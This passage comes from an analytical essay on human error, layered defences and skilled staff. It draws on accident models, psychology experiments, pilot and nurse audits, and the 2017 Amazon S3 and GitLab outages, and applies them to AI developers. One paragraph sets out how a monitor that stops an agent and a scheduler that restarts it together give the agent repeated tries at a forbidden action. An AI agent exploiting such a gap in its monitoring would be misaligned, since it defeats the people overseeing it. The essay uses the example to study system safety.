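Hopkins makes the same point without numbers. He argues that major accidents happen because the barriers people believed in were not in place, not because something extremely improbable occurred. Sometimes the barriers depend on each other so completely that when one fails, the rest fail too, and he cites his book on the Gulf of Mexico blowout for an example. An AI developer may also have fewer working layers than its staff suppose, and Anthropic has admitted that it relied largely on one.

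People who check each other's work are rarely independent, since they tend to have the same training and read the same documents. A team might, for example, wrongly believe that a contractor's test environment has no route to the internet. The engineer who sets up an evaluation there doesn't block outside traffic, because she thinks there is none to block. Her reviewer notices that the block is missing but approves the setup for the same reason. When an alert reports traffic to an outside address, the colleague on duty assumes the address is part of the simulation. None of the three was careless, but a small program that tried to reach the internet from inside the environment would have exposed the error, whatever the team believed.

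The surgical checks have a similar weakness. If someone labels the scan wrongly, the surgeon may mark the wrong side, and the later check may only confirm that the mark matches the record.

Trust between checkers can also make their checks less effective. Two independent readers who each miss 1 error in 20 would together miss 1 in 400. But suppose the second reader skims because a good colleague has already approved the work, and catches only half of what the first one missed. Together they now miss 1 in 40. If the first reader also relaxes, knowing that somebody else will look, and misses 1 in 10, the pair miss 1 in 20, the same as one careful reader working alone. Measuring how much real checkers relax would take trials of added checks.

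### What the holes are and how they line up

Critics have long complained that the model is too vague to use. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) admire it but object that it gives few details on how to apply the theory and "never defines" the holes. Investigators need to know what to look for, preferably before an accident happens. Shappell and Wiegmann therefore built the classification system mentioned earlier, starting from more than 300 naval aviation accidents. It has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that precede them, unsafe supervision, and influences from the wider organisation. In one of their examples, a supervisor pairs two inexperienced pilots and sends them into bad weather at night. A budget cut that reduced everyone's training and flying hours may have contributed to that decision.

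This largely explains what the holes are, but not how often they will line up.

People who use the model also disagree about what it means. For *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) showed the diagram without its labels to people who work on healthcare quality, and analysed the answers of the 85 who said they knew it well. Although they could tick as many interpretations as they liked, only 48 per cent chose the path from hazard to patient harm as a meaning of the arrow, and 31 per cent recognised an active error as one of the holes. On average, 15.3 of their 23 answers agreed with Perneger's own reading, compared with 11.5 expected from guessing. The respondents were volunteers and the questionnaire was untested, but volunteers who say they know the model should understand it better than most people who use it.

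Perneger thinks changes between versions of the model explain some of the confusion. In 1990 unsafe acts were a separate slice, but by 2000 they were holes in the defences. He found that 89 per cent of respondents said plugging a hole would make healthcare safer, while only 32 per cent said adding a slice would. He counts both answers as correct, but if the slices share a weakness, plugging holes is the better approach.

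How the holes come to line up is less clear. Perneger describes them as opening and closing at random and lining up by chance. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the model's harshest critics, also takes it to assume that the barriers are independent. Hopkins replies that real barriers often depend on each other, but that this is not a flaw in the model. He is right that nothing in Reason's text requires independence. Latent conditions can make holes line up without any coincidence, because a single budget cut can rush the reviewers, delay the repair of an alarm and shorten the training course. This is hard to see in the drawing, where separate slices with scattered holes make the alignment look like luck.

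Reason conceded in 2006 that no experiment could refute the model, but said he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it as a picture that people from different professions can use to discuss an accident. Perneger's results weaken that defence, since people can use the same picture and still misunderstand each other. The model seems most useful as a reminder to look beyond the last person who touched the controls, but it gives no basis for estimating how likely an accident is.

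### Accidents in which the parts work

A deeper objection is that some accidents don't consist of failed defences. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have parts that interact in ways nobody planned or can easily see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, with little time to stop and think. Faults that would be trivial on their own can then combine faster than the operators can understand them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

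Leveson argues that an accident can happen even when no part has failed. She treats accidents as failures of control over the whole system. For example, an AI developer might run a monitor that stops an agent when it detects a forbidden action, and a scheduler that restarts any job that stops unexpectedly. Each program works as designed, but together they give the agent unlimited attempts. If the monitor misses 1 attempt in 20 and each attempt is independent, the agent has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

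Hopkins mainly answers another of Leveson's criticisms, that Reason had merely reinvented the domino model of the 1930s. The two models differ because the first domino's fall is sufficient to bring down the rest, whereas in Reason's model each failure is necessary for the accident but none is sufficient, since the next barrier will normally hold. Larouzee and Le Coze add that Leveson misreads the diagram by treating the unsafe act as the final event, when the final event is the accident.

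They don't resolve the case of the monitor and the scheduler. A defender of Reason's model could call the lack of coordination between them a hole, but an investigator can always find such a hole afterwards. Someone who inspected the defences one by one beforehand would have passed both programs, and would have found the danger only by asking what they do together. Hopkins considers Leveson's approach very similar to Reason's. The two may be similar as accounts of past accidents, but they differ more as guides to inspection. Asking what systems do together matters most where automated systems act on each other without a person in between.

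The model also largely leaves out change over time. Safeguard's *Pure reason* calls it a static metaphor that cannot capture the gradual erosion of safety, although Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at one of the slices.

### How an extra layer can make things worse

An extra layer can hide a fault in an earlier one. If two independent layers each miss 1 error in 20, only 1 in 400 gets through both. If the first layer then stops working unnoticed, 1 in 20 gets through, but accidents are still uncommon enough that the staff see no reason to worry. A company with only one layer would discover the breakdown almost immediately. To detect such a failure when there are several layers, staff have to record what each layer catches, or plant harmless errors and see where they stop.

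Each layer also adds settings, exceptions and faults that staff can misunderstand. Perrow argued that safety devices add to the complexity that causes accidents. The Chernobyl operators, for example, were testing a safety device when they destroyed the reactor.

Reason had accepted part of this by 1988. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, one of his early hypotheses was that a more complex system can contain more hidden weaknesses. But he also proposed that a simple system with poor defences is more vulnerable than a complex one with good defences. Both were hypotheses, not findings, and both can be true. Whether a particular layer helps depends on whether it catches errors the others would miss, and on how much trouble it adds. A second approval from a colleague who shares the first approver's assumptions catches few errors that the first approval missed, even if it adds little trouble.

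### Organisations that seldom have accidents

Some organisations run complex and dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. Researchers based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan studied US Navy nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants, and called them high-reliability organisations. According to Reason's summary of their findings, the staff expect to make errors and train to notice and recover from them. They rehearse familiar failures, try to imagine new ones, and treat a local fault as a possible sign of a wider problem. Their managers don't try to remove all variation from human behaviour, because people's adjustments to changing events help keep the system safe.

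The researchers also found that these organisations alternate between central and local control. In routine work, orders come down the hierarchy, and in an emergency the experts at the scene take control until the crisis is over. Perrow had doubted that any organisation could provide both the strict central control that a tightly coupled system needs and the freedom to improvise on the spot that a system with unexpected interactions needs. Reason traces the organisations' flexibility partly to military tradition, since even the civilian ones employ many former military staff who share a clear understanding of the goal.

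The research is evidence against the idea that frequent accidents are unavoidable in complex systems, but it is weaker evidence against Perrow, who claimed only that serious accidents would happen eventually. The organisations had gone several years with almost no catastrophic failures, but an organisation with a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe each year would still have about a 77 per cent chance of getting through five years without one. The researchers also studied only organisations that had succeeded, so they could not tell how many others had the same habits and failed anyway.

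These habits would be harder for an AI developer to copy than they appear. An aircraft carrier's crew can rehearse a fire on deck because they know roughly how fires behave. Engineers who receive a more capable model every few months have to rehearse failures that nobody has seen yet, and they may learn rules from last year's drill that no longer apply.

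## Controlled experiments on whether skill prevents error

Experimenters set the task, so they know what the person was trying to do and how many chances she had to get it wrong. Slip diaries and accident inquiries don't reliably provide this information. Experimenters can also give the same task to people with different levels of skill.

"Skill" here can mean thorough knowledge of a procedure or years of training in a field. Some psychologists have taught students a procedure and then looked for errors that ignorance could not explain. Others have tested chess masters and radiologists on problems from their own fields.

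### Losing one's place after an interruption

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, asked 300 undergraduates to repeat a seven-step procedure whose steps followed the letters of the word UNRAVEL. At each step, the student made a simple decision about a letter and a digit on a screen. At U the student judged whether one character was underlined or italic, at N whether the letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet, and at R whether one character was red or yellow. After L, the student started again at U. Students could recall the order by spelling the word, and a sheet beside the computer listed the rule for each step.

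About once every six steps, the screen changed and students had to type a few characters before resuming the procedure. Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average, and students then went to the wrong step 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent when they had not just been interrupted. Typing two characters took 2.8 seconds, about as long as one step of the procedure, and still raised the error rate from 2.0 to 4.3 per cent. There was roughly one extra error for every 25 of the longer interruptions and one for every 43 of the shorter ones.

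Interruptions did not make the students worse at the decisions themselves. Students gave more wrong answers to the alphabet question than to the colour question, but they lost their place about equally often at both. Altmann and colleagues therefore think that keeping one's place is largely separate from carrying out the steps. They propose that attending to one step brings the next to mind, and that even a brief interruption prevents this.

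These errors are the lapses that Reason described in people who return to a task. Just after an interruption, people repeat steps more often than they skip them. Skill at the steps probably gives little protection. The engineer who releases new models could understand every one of her safety tests and still return to the wrong one after answering a colleague's question.

### Forgetting the last step

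The engineer made a post-completion error when she forgot to restore the logging, as does someone who leaves the original in a photocopier. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) describes a computer game that Byrne and Bovair (1997) used to study such errors. Players switched on a tracker to fire at an enemy ship and had to switch the tracker off after destroying the ship. In the first experiment, they left it on 13 times out of 140, or 9.3 per cent.

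Byrne and Bovair also made some players memorise letters during the game. They had measured each player's working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Low-capacity players who had to memorise letters left the tracker on about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for high-capacity players who did not. Byrne and Bovair argue that destroying the ship completes the main goal, so the leftover step is easily forgotten when working memory is heavily loaded.

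Li and colleagues found much the same error rate in a different task. Students ran a simulated doughnut machine and had to clean it after each order before turning to a second computer for the next one. The analysis covered 31 students with 11 orders each. Without interruptions, they forgot to clean the machine 8.6 per cent of the time. When 75 seconds of mental arithmetic came just before the cleaning step, they forgot it 29.8 per cent of the time. The same interruption earlier in the order made almost no difference, because students still had to do the step that normally reminded them to clean.

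Twenty of the 31 forgot at least once, so the result was not due to a few careless people. As far as the researchers could tell, it was not due to ignorance either, because they had excluded two students who never cleaned the machine and might not have learned that they should.

In a second experiment, with 34 other students, only a third of the orders required cleaning. The students forgot it on about 27 per cent of those orders, compared with 16 per cent of all orders in the first experiment. People seem to forget a step more easily when they need it only occasionally. Restoring a log is such a step, because it is needed only after someone has turned the log off.

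Byrne and Davis (2006) returned to the tracker game and tried praising good performance, reporting poor performance, and retraining players. Players in every group made fewer errors with practice, but none of these measures reliably reduced errors more than practice alone. The error disappeared only when the researchers changed the game so that players had to switch off the tracker before they could complete the task. These results are some evidence against relying on good intentions to prevent errors.

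But the doughnut makers had only two training runs, and the only penalty for a mistake was a beep. An engineer on her fiftieth release has had much more practice and has more reason to avoid mistakes, so her error rate could be well below 8.6 per cent.

### Chess experts and the familiar solution

A familiar method can also stop people from finding a better one. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) describes an experiment that Luchins published in 1942. He gave people five water-measuring puzzles with the same long solution, then puzzles that also had a shorter one. Over 80 per cent kept using the long method. When he gave them a puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of people who had not done the first five. Psychologists call this the Einstellung, or set, effect.

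Solving five puzzles doesn't make someone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues tested 34 strong chess players. The weakest were candidate masters, who are about three standard deviations above the average rated player. Each player saw a position in which White could force checkmate in five moves by a "smothered mate", a queen sacrifice that all young players learn. The position also contained a less familiar mate in three. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit.

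Players who missed the shorter mate then saw almost the same position, but with a bishop on a different square that ruled out the smothered mate. Twenty-four weaker players saw only this second position. The researchers also showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked them to guess how many players would find the shorter one.

| Players | Found the shorter mate when the smothered mate was possible | Found it when the smothered mate was impossible | Success rate the other experts predicted for the first position |
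|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 of 6 | not tested | – |
| International masters | 3 of 6 | all | 86% |
| Masters | 2 of 11 | all | 74% |
| Candidate masters | 0 of 11 | all | 59% |
| Class A (two standard deviations above average) | – | 5 of 8 | – |
| Class B (one above) | – | 1 of 8 | – |
| Class C (average) | – | 0 of 8 | – |

The experts who failed evidently knew enough to find the shorter mate, since they found it once the familiar one was removed. The familiar mate had lowered their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. Other experts badly underestimated the effect, and one insisted that no master would miss the answer. Experienced AI staff might be just as bad at predicting what their colleagues will overlook.

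On this problem, though, more skill either made no difference or helped, and among the best players it helped a great deal. Bilalić and colleagues also showed the first position to some players below candidate master, and none of them found the shorter mate. The grandmasters' perfect score comes from only six people. The researchers' statistical model, fitted to all 34 players, gives an average grandmaster a 64 per cent chance of success.

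The reason the others failed is less clear. Everyone noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter, but those who failed gave up after a median of eight or nine seconds. When the shorter mate was the only one available, masters took 44 seconds on average to find it and candidate masters took two minutes. Some players may have stopped too soon because they already had a good answer. The researchers reply that the successful players searched no longer than the unsuccessful ones. That suggests a difference in effort doesn't explain why only some succeeded, but already having an answer could still have shortened everyone's search.

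Eye movements provide better evidence that the first idea interferes with the search itself. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* that the first idea directed players' attention towards features of the position that fitted it and away from those that didn't. This continued even while the players believed they were looking for alternatives.

In a real game, missing the shorter mate would not have changed the result for these players, since the smothered mate also wins. When later experimenters made the familiar move a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. This suggests that experts are most at risk when the old method works well enough that nothing warns them. The engineer who made the rule-based mistake of rerunning a stalled test was in that position, because the test eventually passed.

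### Radiologists and the gorilla

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on a task. In the best-known demonstration, about half of the people counting passes in a basketball film fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tried a similar test on 24 radiologists, who searched five sets of lung scans for nodules (small abnormal growths). The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 did not report it. The picture faded in and out over five images, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews this study and later work.

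All 25 people without medical training who took the same test also missed the gorilla. The radiologists found more nodules than this group did, so expertise clearly helped with the assigned task. It is doubtful whether expertise also helped them notice the gorilla, because even if training made no difference, all four people who noticed it would be radiologists about 1 time in 20.

A radiologist might reasonably ignore a gorilla in a lung scan because it could not be a real finding. Williams and colleagues ran a more realistic version of the experiment, in which 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules and the final scan also showed a large breast mass. Thirty-three of them did not report the mass. Neither years of experience nor the number of scans they read each week predicted who failed to report it. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where they had no reason to search for nodules.

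A much larger survey of anaesthetists and trainees also found little benefit from experience. Only 34 of 699 reported a gorilla's head hidden in a chest X-ray, including 9 of the 168 with up to five years' experience and 2 of the 74 with sixteen or more. However, respondents were asked only for comments at the end, so some may have seen the gorilla and said nothing.

Experience helped more in other fields. In a simulated traffic stop, 58 per cent of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33 per cent of experienced officers. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that skilled basketball players noticed the gorilla in the film more often than novices did, but argues that expertise can also make the blindness worse. Hults and colleagues suggest that training might work by changing what people expect to see. This would explain the traffic stop result, since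 experienced officers have probably learned to look for guns.

Knowing what to look for seems to matter. In a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, specialists missed lesions in 21 patients in routine readings. Two radiologists whom the researchers had told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in all but four or five patients, on average.

Inattentional blindness doesn't fit neatly into Reason's classification, because the person may carry out a sensible plan as intended. It can still lead to a rule-based mistake if the person overlooks a sign that the usual rule doesn't apply. An engineer reading an error report to find out which test failed could look directly at an abnormal count of commands and not notice it.

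Hiring more able people probably won't stop staff from missing unexpected problems. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles that found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects. Selection may work better where people know what they are searching for. Among airport baggage screeners, for example, conscientiousness scores predicted how many targets they missed in a search task. For unexpected problems, Hults and colleagues propose a second check by someone with different expectations or a different goal. A colleague checking what a new model can connect to might see things that someone checking its version number would miss.

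Researchers in these studies can usually test each person only once, because someone who has seen one gorilla will watch for more. They can therefore estimate what share of a group misses a particular object, but not how often any one person misses things.

### From the laboratory to software work

None of these experiments tested AI developers' staff. The closest comparison is with people who inspect computer code for errors. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reports that inspectors working alone find only 40 to 60 per cent of errors, and fewer if they rush or inspect for too long, while groups find 70 to 80 per cent. Inattentional blindness can hardly be the main reason inspectors miss errors, since they read every line and know they are looking for errors. The figures don't separate experienced inspectors from beginners, so they show that code review is difficult but not how much skill improves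 it.

Studies of people building and checking spreadsheets show a pattern like the one Allwood found in mathematics. By Panko's rough figures, people catch 85 to 99 per cent of slips and lapses such as typing errors, 40 to 60 per cent of wrong formulas, and almost none of the errors in the overall design.

The error rates in the interruption experiments depend heavily on how the researchers designed the tasks. People do routine jobs so accurately that two earlier researchers had to have participants make 50 cups of coffee to get enough errors to analyse. Altmann and colleagues therefore designed every screen to suit all seven steps, so that nothing on it showed which came next. Li and colleagues cleared each part of the doughnut machine after use for the same reason. In many earlier experiments with more informative displays, interrupted people took longer to resume but made no more errors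 than uninterrupted people, perhaps because they used the time to work out where they were. Release software that ticks off each completed step gives an engineer similar help, whereas typing the commands from memory is more like the students' UNRAVEL task.

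## Observed error rates among pilots, nurses and computer operators

Accident files leave out flights on which a pilot made an error but landed safely. Researchers in aviation and nursing have therefore studied how often skilled people err by watching them do ordinary work and writing down what they did. Researchers in computing have relied more on records of failures.

### Counting errors from the jump seat

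In a line operations safety audit (LOSA), a trained observer rides in the cockpit's spare seat on scheduled flights. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) traces the method to 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots used the skills from a new teamwork course once they were back at work. Delta already observed pilots in training and on check flights, but pilots tend to behave well when an examiner is watching.

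The observer records each threat to the flight, such as a storm or a late runway change, and each error the crew make, along with the crew's response and the outcome. Crews can refuse to take part. The observer records no names, dates or flight numbers, and the airline and the pilots' union normally sign an agreement that nobody will use the results for discipline. Analysts and airline staff then review the records together and correct mistakes, such as a missed callout logged as an error when no written procedure requires it.

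Audits use a broader definition of error than Reason's. Robert Helmreich, the University of Texas psychologist who led the research, counted as an error any action or inaction by the crew that departs from what they or their airline intended or expected. This includes violations, termed intentional noncompliance in the audits. Reciting a checklist from memory therefore counts as an error, even if the pilot remembers every item.

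The safeguards exist because pilots who distrust an audit may "fake good performance", as Klinect and colleagues put it. The safeguards seem to have worked at least partly, since crews often broke rules in front of the observers. In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues describe one fleet whose crews commonly failed to complete checklists or even to use them. Neither the airline's own check flights nor government inspections had suggested a problem.

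If the observer's presence still made some crews more careful, the true error rate is higher than the recorded one. The observers also missed errors in a pilot's thinking that didn't show in what the pilot said or did, and any errors made while the observers took rest breaks on long flights.

### What the flight audits found

Observers recorded at least one error on 64 per cent of flights at three airlines that Helmreich and colleagues audited in 1997 and 1998. Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005) gives the same percentage for 1,310 later flights by US airlines. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, and Werfelman (2013), in *Intentionally Noncompliant*, describe the largest collections of such observations. Cord and Powell (2024) describe a military audit in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells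 Us About System Safety*.

| Audits | Flights observed | Flights with an error | Errors per flight | Intentional noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three airlines, 1997–98 | about 320 | 64% | 1.84 | 54% of errors |
| 25 airlines, 2002–06 | 4,532 | about 80% | about 3 | – |
| More than 70 airlines, 1996–2013 | over 20,000 | nearly all | – | 49% of flights |
| US Air Force transport crews, 2019–23 | 700 | – | – | 40% of flights |

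The figures in the third column show that errors are routine among licensed professionals whose employers test them regularly and who would probably die in a serious crash. The rise in the figures doesn't show that pilots got worse, because the airlines and the observers changed from one collection to the next.

Most of these errors did no damage. In the 1997–98 audits, researchers called an error consequential if it led to another error or put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude or an unstable approach to the runway. The last column of the next table is calculated from the other two.

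| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of this type that were consequential | Share of all consequential errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional noncompliance | 54% | 2% | 7% |
| Procedural (meant to follow the procedure but did it wrongly) | 29% | 23% | 46% |
| Communication | 6% | 13% | 5% |
| Proficiency (lacked the knowledge or flying skill) | 5% | 69% | 24% |
| Operational decision (took an unnecessary risk that no rule covered) | 6% | 43% | 18% |

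Proficiency errors were rare, but they made up almost a quarter of the errors with consequences, so hiring and training better pilots should prevent some of the most dangerous ones. But crews who knew the procedure and meant to follow it made the largest share of the errors with consequences. One captain, told to level off at 22,000 feet, pressed the altitude-hold button twice, which switched the function on and then off. Neither pilot noticed until the aircraft had flown through its assigned altitude.

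Crews in the 2002–06 audits also failed to detect or respond to about 45 per cent of their own errors. About a quarter of all errors led to a further error or an undesired state, and roughly a third of flights entered an undesired state at some point. The aircraft nearly always landed safely anyway, which is good evidence that aviation has wide margins of safety. An AI developer has no such record of how much error its own systems can tolerate.

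### Whether crews who break rules make more errors

Later audits make intentional noncompliance look less safe than the 2 per cent figure suggests. Helmreich and colleagues conclude from that figure that pilots choose their violations sensibly, but James Klinect, who ran the company that collected the later audits, told a 2013 conference that about 20 per cent of intentional noncompliance errors had bad outcomes. In the military audit, 40 per cent of flights had at least one such error and 10 per cent had one that the crew mismanaged, although Cord and Powell say this rarely led to an undesired state.

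Crews who broke rules also made more unintentional errors. *On error management* (Helmreich, 2000) reported that crews who violated procedures were 1.4 times more likely to make other types of error. The pattern is steeper in the larger archive, where flights without intentional noncompliance averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, those with one instance averaged 3.9, and those with two or more averaged 7.5. Werfelman adds that all three groups faced about the same number of threats, so bad weather and awkward instructions from controllers probably don't explain the difference.

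A violation sometimes removes the check that would have caught an error. On one flight the first officer ran the after-takeoff checklist from memory, and the captain noticed but said nothing. The first officer then forgot to retract the landing gear.

But the figures can't show how much of the pattern comes from this. A tired or careless crew may break more rules and also make more slips, without either causing the other. Observers also can't ask pilots what they intended, so when a crew misses the same callout four or five times, the audit records one intentional noncompliance error. Some of those crews may just have been forgetful, and counting them as noncompliant would make rule-breakers look more error-prone than they are.

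Even so, a manager who sees a team skipping steps has some reason to expect the team to make other errors, whatever the cause. At an AI developer, one such sign would be staff approving work without reading it, and the company could count these approvals from its logs.

### The employer matters as well as the pilot

*Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) reports averages of 0.86, 1.9 and 2.5 errors per flight at the three airlines audited in 1997–98. The airline with the most errors had the fewest threats, 0.4 per flight against 3.3 at the airline with the fewest errors, but its errors were also the least likely to be consequential. Within a single airline, intentional noncompliance made up 17 per cent of errors in one fleet and 53 per cent in another.

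Three airlines are too few to show why they differed, and they flew different kinds of route. But all the pilots had passed professional training and checks, so licensed pilots can evidently have very different habits. Helmreich and colleagues attribute the differences to the culture of each airline and fleet. They also suggest that a high rate of noncompliance can mean the procedures are badly designed or too numerous.

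Pilots tend to overrate their resistance to error. Helmreich's group surveyed 30,000 pilots, and most said they made decisions as well in an emergency as in normal conditions and performed effectively when tired. In a US teaching hospital, 30 per cent of intensive-care doctors and nurses said they did not make errors. Professionals who overrate themselves in this way may see little point in a second check, and observing them is a better way to measure their error rate than asking them.

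Voluntary incident reports have a different bias. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, classified errors that pilots had reported to a confidential US system and found mainly lapses and mistakes, with relatively few slips. She thinks pilots catch most slips before they lead to anything worth reporting. Air traffic controllers had to catch most of the lapses and mistakes. An AI developer that learned about errors only from its incident reports would probably undercount slips too, and would have little idea how close some of them came to causing harm.

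### Nurses, interruptions and experience

Hospital observers can check what a nurse does against a written order. For *Association of interruptions with increased risk and severity of medication administration error*, Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010) did this on six wards of two teaching hospitals in Sydney. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study shows clear link between interruptions, medication errors*, they watched 98 nurses give drugs 4,271 times. The observers recorded interruptions and procedural failures (departures from the required steps). The researchers then compared these notes with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

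Nurses were interrupted on 53.1 per cent of occasions. *Interruptions associated with medication errors by nurses* (Medical Xpress, 2010) gives the error rates with and without interruptions.

| Interruptions while giving the drug | Procedural failure rate | Clinical error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 25.3% |
| Three | 84.6% | 38.9% |

The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3 per cent without interruption and 4.7 per cent with four interruptions. The interruptions were not random, so some of the increase may have come from the work itself. A complicated set of drugs is easier to get wrong and also takes longer to prepare, which leaves more time for interruptions. The laboratory experiments in which researchers controlled the interruptions make it likely that interruptions caused at least part of the increase.

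Even without interruptions, a clinical error rate of a quarter is high, and the researchers describe interruptions as only one contributor. Quiet rooms might therefore prevent some errors among an AI developer's staff, but most would remain if their work resembles nursing in this respect.

Westbrook and colleagues found that more experienced nurses were no less likely to make clinical errors and had higher rates of procedural failure, the finding that bears most directly on the claim that skilled staff are safe. Experienced nurses may have learned which steps they could usually skip, or they may have had busier shifts and sicker patients. The study suggests that once nurses are working on a ward, further years of practice don't reduce these errors. It doesn't show that an untrained person would do as well, since the nurses were volunteers who were already doing the job.

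Error rates also depend on what observers count as an error. *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors* describes a later trial in which observers watched drug rounds in several hospitals. During the main period, they found at least one error in 188 of 2,653 opportunities (7.1 per cent) in one group and 210 of 3,373 (6.2 per cent) in the other. Nurses there may have been more careful than those in Sydney, but different definitions and methods could easily account for a gap that large. Most errors had no clinical effect on the patient (68.1 per cent in the first group and 80.3 per cent in the second), and none was life-threatening.

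### Error rates and failure records in computing

People who write code or type commands also make errors at a measurable rate. Panko puts accuracy at 99.5 to 99.8 per cent for mechanical actions such as typing a word, and at 95 to 98 per cent for writing a line of code or a spreadsheet formula. Even at these rates, an error becomes likely over a long series of actions. If a person gets each formula right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has about an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error. If each formula were ten times less likely to be wrong, the chance would still be about 18 per cent.

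Much the same calculation applies to an engineer who writes a long configuration file from scratch. Software that rejects impossible values would help, but it wouldn't catch a permitted value that is wrong for that particular job.

Research on the operation of large computer services starts from failures, so it shows what share of them involved human error but not how often operators err. In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003), Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson examined problem records and post-incident reports from several large internet services. Operator error was the largest cause of failure at most of them, and configuration errors were the largest category of operator error. This doesn't mean that the operators were less reliable than the hardware, because spare machines take over when one breaks but don't help when an operator gives the same wrong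 instruction to every machine.

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined cases from a commercial storage company and several widely used open-source programs. Most involved a wrong value for a setting, and many of those values broke a format or consistency rule that software could have checked. The programs often gave no message pointing to the faulty setting. Many of the errors were made by customers running someone else's product, so the product's own developers might have made fewer.

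Failure to follow procedures was the most common explanation data centre operators gave for major outages due to human error, according to the *Annual Outage Analysis 2025* from the Uptime Institute, an industry advisory body. This could include forgotten steps as well as deliberate shortcuts. The explanations are also the operators' own judgements, and it is easier for a manager to say that staff ignored a procedure than that the procedure was bad.

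Two incidents from early 2017 show in more detail how such errors happen. The companies involved published accounts of what went wrong. The incidents are famous because the damage was so public, so they can't show how often a wrong command does harm.

### Amazon's storage outage, February 2017

Amazon Web Services rents computing and storage to other companies, many of which keep the files for their websites and apps in a service called S3. On 28 February 2017 the S3 team was investigating why its billing system was slow. An authorized team member, following an established procedure, ran a command to take a small number of servers out of service. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed many more servers than intended.

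Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) explains that the extra servers supported two other parts of S3, one that indexed the location of every file in that region and one that allocated space for new files. Both had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. The team had not fully restarted either in its larger regions for years, and S3 had grown enormously in the meantime, so the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected.

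S3 was unavailable in the region for several hours, and other Amazon services that relied on it also failed. For part of that time, Amazon could not properly update the web page where it reports outages to customers, because the software for updating it also depended on S3.

The wrong input was probably a slip, but Amazon doesn't say what the person typed or why. If they believed the wrong value was correct, it was a mistake. Nothing in the account suggests a violation. Vetting the person again or reminding them to follow the procedure would not have prevented the error.

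There were also latent conditions. The tool allowed one command to remove many servers quickly, without checking that enough would remain. Amazon later slowed the tool down and blocked it from taking any part of the system below its minimum capacity. The status page also depended on S3, which was a common-cause weakness.

### GitLab's deleted database, January 2017

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss their code. In January 2017 it kept user accounts, comments and other records in a main database, and a second server held a continuously updated copy. On 31 January a heavy load, partly caused by spammers, made the copy fall so far behind that it could no longer catch up.

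To rebuild the copy, engineers had to empty the second server's data directory and transfer everything again from the main server. The transfer program appeared to hang without explanation. One engineer, working late in the evening, suspected that files left over from an earlier attempt were blocking it and decided to delete the directory. He ran the command on the main server instead of the second one. He realised almost at once and stopped it, but most of the data was already gone.

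The engineers could not restore the database from the copy because they had already emptied it. GitLab's *Postmortem of Database Outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the scheduled daily backup had also been failing, because it used a version of the backup program that didn't match the database. The mail system had rejected the job's email warnings because they lacked a required signature. GitLab had not turned on the cloud provider's regular whole-disk snapshots for its database servers.

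An engineer happened to have made a snapshot by hand some hours earlier for a different purpose. GitLab restored the site from it but permanently lost the comments, accounts and other database changes made after the snapshot. GitLab stored the code separately, so it survived.

Deleting the data on the wrong server was a slip. It resembles Norman's mode errors, because the command was right for the other server and the two command windows looked very similar. GitLab later planned to make each window show more clearly which server it was connected to.

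The decision to delete the directory at all looks more like a knowledge-based mistake. The transfer program had probably been waiting for the main server to start sending data. It normally displays nothing while it waits, and GitLab's instructions didn't mention this. A clearer label on the window would have prevented the slip, but the engineer would still have had the wrong explanation for the delay.

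The failed backups were latent conditions. Faults in several backup methods could persist at the same time because nobody at GitLab was responsible for checking that the company could restore its data. The engineer noticed his slip within moments, but his colleagues discovered that the daily backups were missing only when they needed one.

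## Records and surveys of routine violations by experienced staff

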